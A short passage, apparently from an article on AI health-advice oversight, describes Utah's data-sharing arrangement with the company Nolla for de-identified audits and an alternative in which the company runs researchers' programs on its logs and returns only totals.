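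Utah's agreement with Nolla takes the opposite approach. The company generally may not sell or share patients' data, but it may share them with state-vetted outside auditors if it de-identifies individual records. These auditors can work with records from the system they are judging, which no public dataset offers. However, other researchers can't repeat their work, and an auditor with de-identified records may not be able to tell whether a patient later went to hospital with a reaction. Someone with access to both the company's and the hospital's records would have to match them before removing the names.

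A company could also keep the data and run researchers' programs on it, returning only the totals. A program might search the logs for advice to stop taking a medicine, for example. This would protect users and most trade secrets, and Williams and colleagues already publish their own results as totals. An auditor would still need to confirm that the company ran the program on all the logs it was supposed to search.
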